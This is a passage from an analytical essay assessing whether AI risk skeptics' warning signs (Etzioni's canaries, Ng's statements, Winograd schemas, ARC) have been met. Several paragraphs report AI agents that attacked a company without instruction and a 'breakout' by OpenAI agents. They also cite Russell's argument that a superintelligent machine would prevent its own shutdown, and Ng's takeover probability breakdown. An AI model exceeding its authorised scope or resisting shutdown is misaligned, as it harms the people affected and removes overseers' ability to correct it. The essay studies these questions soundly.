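Dialogue was the first of Etzioni's canaries to fall. When he spoke to Etchemendy in October 2020, he said that none had fallen yet and that GPT-3 couldn't understand a single sentence in the rich way a ten-year-old does. OpenAI released ChatGPT 25 months later. People have since held long conversations with chatbots about law, medicine and their marriages, and Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models in 2025.

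A skeptic could object that the conversation only sounds substantive. Etzioni agreed in the interview that the Turing test, as people had run it, mostly measured human gullibility, and he offered a stricter version. He would give the machine the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, including the essay, before any chat about the weather. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the exam's reading and writing section and 700 on mathematics. The SAT was only the start of Etzioni's stricter test, but the sign in his article required much less and, by his own wording, has been met.

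Etzioni's warning sign about self-driving cars has been partly met. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, the company that runs most of them, reported on 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The figures come from the company, and the distance is too short to compare death rates. Roughly 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so fewer than one death would be expected over that distance even with human drivers.

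The cars also keep to areas that Waymo has prepared for them, which human drivers generally don't need. Remote staff advise the cars when the software can't resolve a situation. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses, a basic driving error. Etzioni had said in advance that fewer accidents would not be enough, so a low crash rate alone doesn't satisfy his condition. Still, the cars crash much less often than people do across much of Phoenix, which goes a good part of the way toward meeting it.

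Etzioni's warning sign of AI doctors has also been partly met, with better results in trials than in ordinary practice. In 2025 *Nature* published a Google trial in which actors playing patients consulted either a medical chatbot called AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors by text, without knowing which. Specialists rated the chatbot higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But text chat suits a chatbot better than a doctor, and actors don't present some of the difficulties of real patients, such as multiple illnesses and missing medical records.

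Clinics have mostly used AI as an assistant. In a study that OpenAI ran with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had an AI checking their work made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors over nearly 40,000 visits, but the clinician still made each decision. In January 2026 the state of Utah began letting an AI service renew some routine prescriptions by itself. This gives AI real authority over a very small part of medicine, whereas Etzioni's warning sign was an AI that could do a doctor's whole job.

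Of Etzioni's warning signs, AI that sets its own learning problems is the hardest to judge, because a machine can do each part of what he described without doing all of it unprompted. Agents now routinely write loss functions and use other models to label data, usually after a person has given them a goal. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, invents and improves algorithms, and it sped up part of the training of Google's own models. People still supply the scoring program that defines what counts as better, so by Etzioni's standard AlphaEvolve does not set its own problems.

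The Tokyo company Sakana AI has gone further. Its AI Scientist system proposes questions in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers, and in 2025 one of its papers scored well enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop. But people chose the system's field, the workshop and the three papers to submit. The sign is partly met, because the system formulated its own problems within that field. It did not decide for itself what was worth learning, and Etzioni probably cared most about that part.

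### Whether there was "ample time"

Etzioni argued that human-level AI was a long way off and that at least one warning sign would appear before it arrived. Once a sign appeared, he wrote, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and identify red lines that AI must not cross. He concluded that worrying before then distracted people from present problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and its use in criminal sentencing.

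Etzioni's premise that a warning would come first has held up well. AI met his warning sign for dialogue while human-level AI was still some way off, and anyone watching could see it. His estimate that AI was decades away from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child is harder to judge. AI can now write working software, which a five-year-old can't, but no robot can yet do some of the things she does with her hands.

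Etzioni's critics objected most strongly to his claim of "ample time." *Response to Oren Etzioni* accepts that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would be a sign that human-level AI was close, but argues that little time would then be left and that preparing may take many years. The essay, written as Covid was beginning to spread, compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has started. One commenter adds that early safety research could show which approaches to AI are easiest to control, which is only useful before developers have settled on one.

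The four canaries don't give the same amount of warning. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to choose such signs in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Experts list the milestones on the way to some event and draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A good canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or one that all later milestones depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method using interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning still lacked, and picked three candidates, including a flexible memory that a system can update as it learns. They drew the arrows themselves and call the result far from definitive.

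By that standard, dialogue, driving and medicine are mostly end products, which require many underlying abilities but lead to few new ones. An AI that sets its own learning problems could help build the next AI. That makes it the best canary on Etzioni's list, but it would probably also leave the least time to respond. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between milestones, and they warn that reaching a canary could sometimes set off very rapid progress.

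The order in which the signs appeared has worked in Etzioni's favor. The one that gave the most warning came first, and four years later there is still no human-level AI by most people's definitions. He can already reasonably say that there were at least four years of warning.

The evidence is mixed on whether anyone used the ample time Etzioni expected. European law now covers loss of control and models that copy themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). But researchers told NPR in September 2026 that the leading companies were racing ahead while safety lagged (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that upcoming models could automate AI research and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt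 AI Race Grow*). If he is right, little of that time remains. He works for a company with an interest in seeming close to superintelligence, so his forecast is weak evidence, but he was also arguing for more caution.

Off-switches may not be enough either. Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry* that a superintelligent machine would foresee an attempt to switch it off and prevent it, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Such machines don't exist yet. Companies can still shut down the ones they have, which is partly why many people remain calm.

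Etzioni's reasoning is a version of what philosophers call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, which holds that AI would have to pass through many stages before it could threaten everyone, and that people could step in at any of them. The argument has real support. Aryeh Englander made a related point in *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020), which he posted to the Effective Altruism Forum the week Etzioni's article came out. He wrote that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before anyone could use driverless cars and AI doctors in practice. That has roughly happened with cars. Whether those solutions would work for a far more capable system is, as he said, a separate debate.

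In 2020 Etzioni offered dialogue as a point at which Ng's Mars joke would stop being entirely correct. Machines reached that point, and a year later Ng told the US Senate that fears of catastrophe were vastly overhyped. Waiting for warning signs is only safe if people recognize them and act, so skeptics who argue for waiting undermine their own case if they ignore a sign when it appears.

### What Ng says now

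*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, is still the most detailed account of why Ng isn't worried. In it he breaks an AI takeover into steps and estimates the chance of each over the next hundred years. He gives less than a 0.1 percent chance that a leading AI goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 percent that other leading AIs fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 percent that it gains the power to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than one in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of fewer than 800 lives in a century.

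Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. Its weak point is that the probability of each step has to be estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. If one leading AI went rogue because of a flaw in its training, rivals trained in much the same way might share that flaw. Raising the last two figures from 1 percent to 10 percent would make the answer one in 100,000. His first figure matters just as much, and he gave little evidence for it beyond saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

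The Mars comparison includes no warning sign, but Ng gave one in the same statement. He thought that before AI let a terrorist group build a biological weapon, it would let drug companies create numerous cures quickly and cheaply. That hasn't happened, since each new medicine still takes years of trials. It may also be a poor warning sign. Unlike a weapon, a cure has to be safe and effective in people and satisfy a regulator, so AI could become able to design dangerous organisms well before it produces many cheap medicines.

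His later writing concentrates on motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in his newsletter, he tried to explain why well-informed people warn of extinction, and pointed to companies that want to attract investors and to burden their competitors with regulation. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*, he proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", which is meant to show whether AGI has arrived, not whether to worry. By March 2026 he was saying that AGI was decades away, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). In 2015 he had put evil AI hundreds or thousands of years off. He hasn't contradicted himself, because AGI and evil AI aren't the same thing, but Russell's asteroid comparison was about an event decades away.

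When the alarm spread in September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin remarks that his wording had barely changed in three years. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'* reports that Ng acknowledged cybersecurity as a real risk. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports his speech at a New Delhi conference on 22 October, where he said the Hugging Face attack resulted from engineering problems. He compared AI to aviation, in which engineers made planes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He also said that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and that companies have an incentive to claim "my rogue AI did it".

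He is right that "rogue AI" makes a convenient excuse. But unlike a hammer, the agents in July chose their target, attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. The aviation comparison assumes that people survive each failure and learn from it. People who fear extinction mainly dispute that assumption, because they think one failure could be too large for anyone to learn from.

In 2015 Ng argued that the danger was too far away to work on. Now he says that engineers are working on it and that it was never going to kill everyone. He may be right, but this is a different reason for calm, and in these statements he doesn't say whether he still holds the old one. By the verdicts set out earlier, the Mars comparison is untestable, and Ng never promised to become concerned. His bioweapon sign has not been met.

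### What Etzioni says now

Etzioni did set a condition, and by his own wording it has been met, since he required only one of his warning signs and the one about dialogue has been fully met. The other three have been partly met.

Early in 2026, Etzioni spoke at an event in Bellevue, near Seattle, that GeekWire covered. He had once grown so tired of following ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions that he asked it whether it worked for him or he worked for it. He disagreed with Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's description of AI as a new digital species, saying, "These are still tools." He complained that an agent can save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, and said "artificial reliability" was still a ways off. He didn't mention the canaries, but he did worry about thousands of agents flooding elections, down to school-board races, with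 fake media.

In October Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *Etzioni on AI* (2026), his column about the debate, he writes that neither man trusts companies to regulate themselves, and that both would limit an AI system's access to what its task requires. They disagreed about whether the summer's breakout by OpenAI's agents was a case of rogue AI or of human error. Limiting access is a modest red line, and if he thinks self-regulation won't work, he presumably doesn't think the companies' voluntary promises at the White House are enough. So he now supports some of the preparation he had said should follow a dead canary. He hasn't linked that support to the canaries, and he still sounds calm about loss of control.

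Etzioni's complaint about reliability would be a good reason to revise the condition. He had raised the concern before the condition was met, writing in 2020 that AI could fail disastrously in unusual situations, and reliability is a large part of what separates a chatbot from a doctor. He could say that dialogue turned out to be too easy a test, and that he will worry when an agent can do a week's work unsupervised without producing garbage. That would count as "revised with reasons." For now, the condition is rated "met" and the rest "no response found."

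## Tests of language understanding and common sense

The trophy question that Etzioni asked Alexa comes from the Winograd schema challenge, the best-known test of machine common sense in the 2010s. Its designers wanted a test that no program could pass by trickery. Language models matched people on it in 2019, and several of its designers and promoters later explained in print why this result meant much less than they had expected.

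### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The most famous begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends in either "large" or "small". The word "it" means the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. Most people get this right without noticing the ambiguity.

The grammar and the nearest noun are the same in both sentences, so neither helps a program find the right answer. Any rule that ignores the last word gives the same answer for both sentences and is wrong for one of them. The testers planned to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a rule would score about 50 percent. Doing better apparently required knowing that a thing fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container.

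Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the test in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a similar pair of sentences, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, which chatbots could do well on by dodging questions. According to Isaak and Michael's *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, he said that anything answering a series of these questions correctly was probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people".

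His rules excluded easy items, such as a sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. The rules also excluded a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Ernest Davis of New York University, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three schemas an hour, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

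### The 2016 contest

The speech-technology company Nuance offered $25,000 to any program that scored at least 90 percent and came within five points of human performance. Six programs from four teams entered the contest at an AI conference in New York in July 2016. The opening round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, most of them from books, because those are easier to collect than Winograd schemas. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that no program did well enough to reach the round with schemas, so the organisers never held it.

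Scores in the Winograd Schema Challenge ran from 32 to 48 percent, and two entries rose to 58 percent after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the question files. Random guessing would have averaged 44 percent, according to Charlie Ortiz, one of the organisers, in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*. Quartz mistakenly assumed that every question had only two possible answers, and wrote that the entries did no better than guessing. The best entries did slightly better than chance, but not convincingly, because a guesser's score on 60 questions will often be six points above or below 44 by luck alone, and 58 was the best of six attempts. When 21 people tried the materials beforehand, 91 percent of their answers were the intended ones (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*).

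Ortiz also said that a program that won convincingly would have "demonstrated a significant amount of commonsense knowledge", although other problems in AI would remain. Nobody won. The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but it never ran a second time, and Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted it, later announced that Nuance had withdrawn its sponsorship and the prize.

### A forecast from the conference stage

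Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, describes questioning a panel of famous AI researchers in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The panel had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, on which the best recent result was in the 50 to 60 percent range, and said "we will not get 80, 90%" in that time, whatever techniques people used.

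Yudkowsky doesn't name the speaker or the conference. He wrote in October 2017 that the forecast had about a year left to run, which puts the deadline in late 2018 or early 2019. He also said that a breakthrough had come within months and mentioned a paper reporting up to 70 percent. This appears to be a 2017 paper that Kocijan and colleagues list at 70 percent, with a warning that it used a modified set of questions, which usually means a hand-picked one.

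The best result before the deadline on the standard collection of 273 sentences was much lower. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) used a language model to compare two versions of each sentence, replacing the pronoun with each candidate, such as "the trophy" or "the suitcase", and chose the more probable version. Kocijan and colleagues give its score as 63.7 percent. The panellist was right, but the forecast would have failed if it had run for another year.

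| Date | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, with no special training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with training on about 40,000 similar problems | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, with no special training | 88.3% |
| For comparison | People, tested on 143 of the schemas | 92.1% |

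Yudkowsky thought the silence mattered more than the answers. He argued that someone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should easily be able to name something it can't do in two. That is a little unfair to the panel. Finding the *least* impressive impossible thing takes some thought, and a public mistake would have been embarrassing. Long forecasts don't always depend on short ones either, since climate scientists can predict a warmer century without knowing next month's weather. Still, the speaker picked a specific task, a number and a deadline, and was nearly proved wrong, which suggests that even experts had little idea how quickly the field was moving. By the standards set out earlier, this was a capability forecast that came true, and the speaker never said they would be worried if it failed.

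### Why the test's own advocates were unimpressed

Three of the five people who wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* had a stake in the test. Davis and Leora Morgenstern had developed it with Levesque, and Gary Marcus had helped to promote it. The five published the paper in early 2022 and updated it after ChatGPT appeared. They concluded that programs had beaten the challenge without acquiring common sense.

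They point out that some items had shortcuts despite the rules. Other researchers found that word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, if a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people often write about repairing roofs. But this can't explain much, because a model that scored 90.1 percent and got all 37 right would still have answered about 89 percent of the others correctly.

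A more serious objection is that special training may teach a system only to pass pronoun tests. Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that the scores of specially trained systems fell sharply when the researchers used stricter scoring and removed clues left in the data. However, GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent without special training, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis doesn't cover systems like it. Leaked answers don't fully explain the scores either, because specially trained systems reached 89 percent on a reworded version of the test whose questions came from an unpublished collection.

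Their best argument is that a language model might pick the right noun in the trophy sentence using patterns in half a trillion words and be unable to use the underlying fact anywhere else. Knowing that a large object won't fit into a small container also helps a person pack a suitcase, follow a film in which someone packs one, or program a robot to do it. They write that they were wrong to assume that a machine would solve the problem the way people do.

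The organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge could have known earlier that programs might pass it without understanding language, because people had warned them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Ernest Davis, one of the organisers, to predict that engineers would find clever tricks for the schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably crack the test. Vid Kocijan, first author of "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to score well above chance. Others had suggested making programs explain their answers, but the organisers left this out because they had no clear way to grade explanations.

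The paper therefore contradicts what Levesque and Ortiz had said a passing score would show. But its writers admit that their earlier arguments "turned out to be false", and they give a reason that critics had offered years before the result. They suggest that a better test might have a program read a long document and give free-form answers to free-form questions, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Office workers now ask chatbots to do both every day, so AI has at least partly passed this test too. The paper is harder to defend where it says that the abilities of systems such as ChatGPT, "even if consistent", don't prove that artificially intelligent agents exist. The writers should explain what would prove it if consistent ability doesn't.

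The test is rated "met" as a test and "revised with reasons" as a claim about understanding. On risk, it is rated "never promised concern", because none of its designers said in these works that they would worry about catastrophe when a program passed.

### Harder versions

Researchers at the Allen Institute then built a harder set of schemas, WinoGrande, released in 2019. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems and used an algorithm to remove those that simple pattern-matching could solve. People scored 94 percent on the remaining problems, and the system that had just beaten the original test scored 79.1 percent. By 2021 another system had reached 91.3 percent. Kocijan and colleagues criticize the questions as well as the systems' answers. In one question, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other is square, and the solver must choose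 which, although the answer is already in the sentence.

Other researchers returned to explanations. WinoWhy and WinoLogic ask a system to recognize the correct reason for an answer, and when Kocijan and colleagues wrote, systems that solved the schemas often failed at this. That was good evidence for their side in 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about today's chatbots, which can explain the trophy sentence to a child. That sentence is a poor test of them, though, because hundreds of articles have explained it. Winoground asks a system to match two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", to the right images. The systems of 2022 did little better than chance.

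### GPT-3 and the grape juice

Marcus and Davis also tested common sense directly in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, typed in their prompts, and GPT-3 continued the text. In one prompt, you absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 had you drink it and die. When a doorway was too narrow for a dining table, GPT-3 had you cut the door in half with a table saw. It sent a lawyer with stained trousers to court in a bathing suit. When two of six frogs left a log and three more arrived, it gave the new total as seventeen. Marcus and Davis tried 157 prompts and judged a little under half of the answers successful.

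Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 that summer, thought such lists proved little. He argued that a bad answer may only show that the prompt was poor, whereas a good one shows that the model has the knowledge. The juice story illustrates his point, since it reads like the opening of a murder mystery, a genre in which the drinker usually dies. Marcus and Davis had anticipated this reply. They wrote that if GPT-3 gets a question right only with the right wording, nobody can rely on the answer, because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work.

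Current chatbots handle all these prompts. They tell you to drink the juice, to turn the table on its side or take off its legs, and to borrow some trousers, and they count seven frogs. Their developers may have trained them on the article itself, so their success on those exact prompts proves little. But millions of people ask chatbots similar questions in their own words, and replies as strange as GPT-3's are now rare enough to make news. The verdict on the individual failures is "met". Marcus and Davis's complaint about reliability, made in the same article, has held up better. They hadn't tied either complaint to catastrophe, so the verdict on their response is again "never promised concern".

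Models still make some common-sense mistakes, and people keep finding new ones. In February 2026 a question spread online: if the car wash is 50 metres away and you want to wash your car, should you walk or drive? Many leading models recommended walking because it was so close. The software company Opper put the question to 53 models, and most got it wrong on the first try. The stronger models chose driving, because the car has to be at the car wash. Opper also polled people, and nearly three in ten chose walking.

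SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations. Nine people without special expertise averaged about 84 percent on it. The best model scored about 42 percent in autumn 2024 and about 76 percent in November 2025.

The gaps are wider when a system has to use an idea as well as describe it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues found that models defined concepts correctly 94 percent of the time but often failed to apply them. One model explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't. Most of the models were from 2024, so the failure rate has probably fallen. Video generators did worse on everyday physics. In *VideoPhy-2* (2025), Hritik Bansal and colleagues found that the best one both matched the request and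 obeyed physics in only 22 percent of the hardest cases. These results support Kocijan and colleagues' point about transfer, although video generators are different systems from those that answer questions.

### The octopus

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, raised a deeper objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. They imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

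The octopus gets through small talk easily, since A's messages resemble earlier ones. Then A invents a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, though it might fool A by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help.

Their argument depends on defining meaning as the link between a language's form (its marks and sounds) and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn this link because it has no access to what speakers intend. However well it predicts the next word, it has learned only about form. They conclude that no test score could show that it had learned meaning.

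In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a plea for help from someone chased by a bear and armed only with sticks, and its replies were useless. Branwen gave GPT-3 similar prompts within months and got sensible advice. This undermines their illustration but not their argument, because they can say that GPT-3 had simply read more about bears, and by their definition of understanding they would be right.

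Critics therefore dispute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts, which a model could pick up from text. In an experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They found that the network represented where the pieces stood, and when they altered this representation, the network's moves changed to match. The network had learned something about the situation the moves described from form alone. Bender and Koller could still reply that it doesn't know that Othello is a game or that its pieces are things.

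Their argument also covers fewer systems than it did. They limited it to training on form alone, and they accepted that a system might learn meaning from form combined with something else. One of their examples of form alone was a program trained on computer code but not on what the code does when it runs. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and coding agents run their programs and get the results back. Whether that is enough to supply meaning is an open question, but the octopus on its cable is no longer a good analogy for these systems.

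The octopus argument is "untestable" as a test of AI, and the paper never said that an AI passing it would be cause for concern. The argument also gives little comfort about danger, since the octopus cuts off communication between two people and impersonates one of them without understanding a word.

### Who took comfort from these tests

Most of the people who built tests of common sense, or argued about understanding, were interested in those subjects themselves, but others used the results to reassure people about AI. Quartz opened its report on the 2016 contest with the fear of a "robot takeover" and said the "good news for us humans" was that computers had less common sense than a toddler. Etzioni used the trophy question to offer similar reassurance. Yudkowsky complained that heads of AI laboratories regularly cited their systems' lack of common sense as a reason to think AGI was decades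 away.

Bender later took a position on risk in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismiss predictions of both AI doom and AI utopia as hype. Their reasons include who profits from such talk and which present harms it hides, so they could still hold that position if the octopus argument failed.

Mind Matters (2020), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, went furthest in offering a test. It said that "we can relax" because machines do not yet have common sense, and used Winograd's sentence about the councilmen as an example. It also said that a system has common sense if it can get the gist of a newspaper's front page. Chatbots now do this routinely, with some errors of detail, so the test counts as "met". Mind Matters never said it would worry once a system passed, but by its own test it can no longer cite a lack of common sense as a reason to relax.

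## Abstract puzzles: the ARC tests

In November 2019, the month a language model reached 90 percent on the Winograd schemas, François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test he hoped no program could pass just by training on a lot of text. AI systems have since nearly saturated ARC and its two successors, but the organization that runs the tests, which Chollet co-founded, says this is not AGI. Chollet is also a risk skeptic, and he published his reasons two years before the test.

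### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC task shows, on average, about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the whole answer from scratch. In the invented example below, numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

```
Pair 1               Pair 2               New grid
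before    after      before    after      before    after
0 3 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 0 6 0   0 0 0 0    5 5 5 5
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
4 4 4 0   4 4 4 0    0 8 8 0   0 8 8 0    0 6 0 0      ?
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
0 0 2 0   0 0 0 0    1 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    7 7 0 0
```

A person sees each "before" grid as three objects rather than 20 cells. In both pairs the top and bottom objects vanish and the middle one stays, so the answer is the new grid with only the 6 left in place. But "delete the smallest objects" also fits both pairs, and on the new grid that rule wrongly deletes the 6 and keeps the two bars.

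The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. Chollet tried to rely only on knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects hold together, small numbers can be compared, and shapes can be symmetrical. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill when they meant to measure intelligence. Developers can "buy" skill at a game with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and summarized each task's contribution roughly like this:

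(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond anything the system or its developers prepared for. If one player masters a new card game in ten rounds and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they end up playing equally well.

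Chollet used the definition to answer the complaint about the AI effect. People learn chess with the same general ability they use for everything else, and a chess program may lack that ability. He concluded that no single feat demonstrates intelligence unless it consists of learning many unfamiliar things. He published this argument before large language models had passed any professional exams, so he can fairly use it to discount those results. It is harder for him to discount success on ARC this way, because he designed ARC to test that kind of learning.

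Other writers accept only part of the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence and doubts that it is all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

### The 2017 essay

In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people would design a better one, and so on until AI far surpassed human intelligence. He argued that intelligence can't grow on its own because it depends on a body, a culture and an environment as well as a brain. He took the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems, to mean that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that the human mind is specialized in being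 human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. He also argued that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress stays fairly steady because each advance runs into new bottlenecks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including worlds without patterns, but our world is full of patterns. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works well for one biased coin, whereas a rule that learns from previous tosses soon works well for any coin. Some problem-solvers are therefore more general than others in our world. Humans, for example, are more general than octopuses and have walked on the Moon.

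Yudkowsky was right about the theorem, but he said he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss, because an AI that designs better AIs may still have to wait for chips and experiments.

The essay also relied on the fact that AI systems at the time were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". ARC results have proved relevant to that part of the argument.

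### What solving ARC was supposed to show

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI with a handful of examples to do a wide range of tasks that normally require "human-level, human-like fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might prove entirely wrong, especially if ARC had shortcuts he hadn't foreseen. He noted that researchers in the 1970s had hoped for too much from chess.

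Early in 2024 he was still sure that language models lacked this ability. In a February post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he called them "a big curve fit to a very large dataset". That summer he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, with $600,000 for any program that passed 85 percent on a secret set of 100 tasks under the contest's computing limits. The organizers had renamed the test ARC-AGI, and their website promoted it as the only formal benchmark of AGI. The best entry scored about 54 percent.

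In December OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning model o3 tested outside the contest. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports scores of 75.7 percent at an estimated $26 a puzzle and 87.5 percent at about $4,560 a puzzle. The organizers had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of ARC's public training tasks, which the rules had always allowed.

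Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He also wrote that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI", which he said the organizers had repeated dozens of times that year. Two weeks later he wrote, in another post that Willison reproduces, that ARC was the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. Passing it, he said, showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but showed "rather little" about how close the system was to human intelligence.

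Failing a test can show that someone lacks an ability even if passing it doesn't show that they have it in full. Someone who can't read the top line of an optician's chart has very poor eyesight, but someone who can may still need glasses. Chollet claimed much more than this for ARC in 2019 than he did after a machine passed it. He called many of the tasks "intellectually challenging" in 2019 and expected a human-level solver to have something close to the scope of human thought.

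He had evidence for the lower estimate. Programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50 percent years earlier, and by the end of 2024 a combination of contest entries that used little computing power could score 81 percent. This was the kind of shortcut he had warned about. He also conceded an important point to the other side, that o3 could adapt to tasks that were new to it. He thought it did this by searching through possible solutions, which earlier language models did not do, but he admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 worked. If o3 counts as a language model, as most people would now say, his February description of all language models stopped being true after ten months.

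In the same December article, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI.

### The scores

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids and combines more rules in each puzzle. In his December article, Chollet expected o3 to score below 30 percent on it and a smart person to score over 95. The best published result in May 2025 was 3.0 percent, and about a year later leading models passed 90. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, turned the grids into small turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes.

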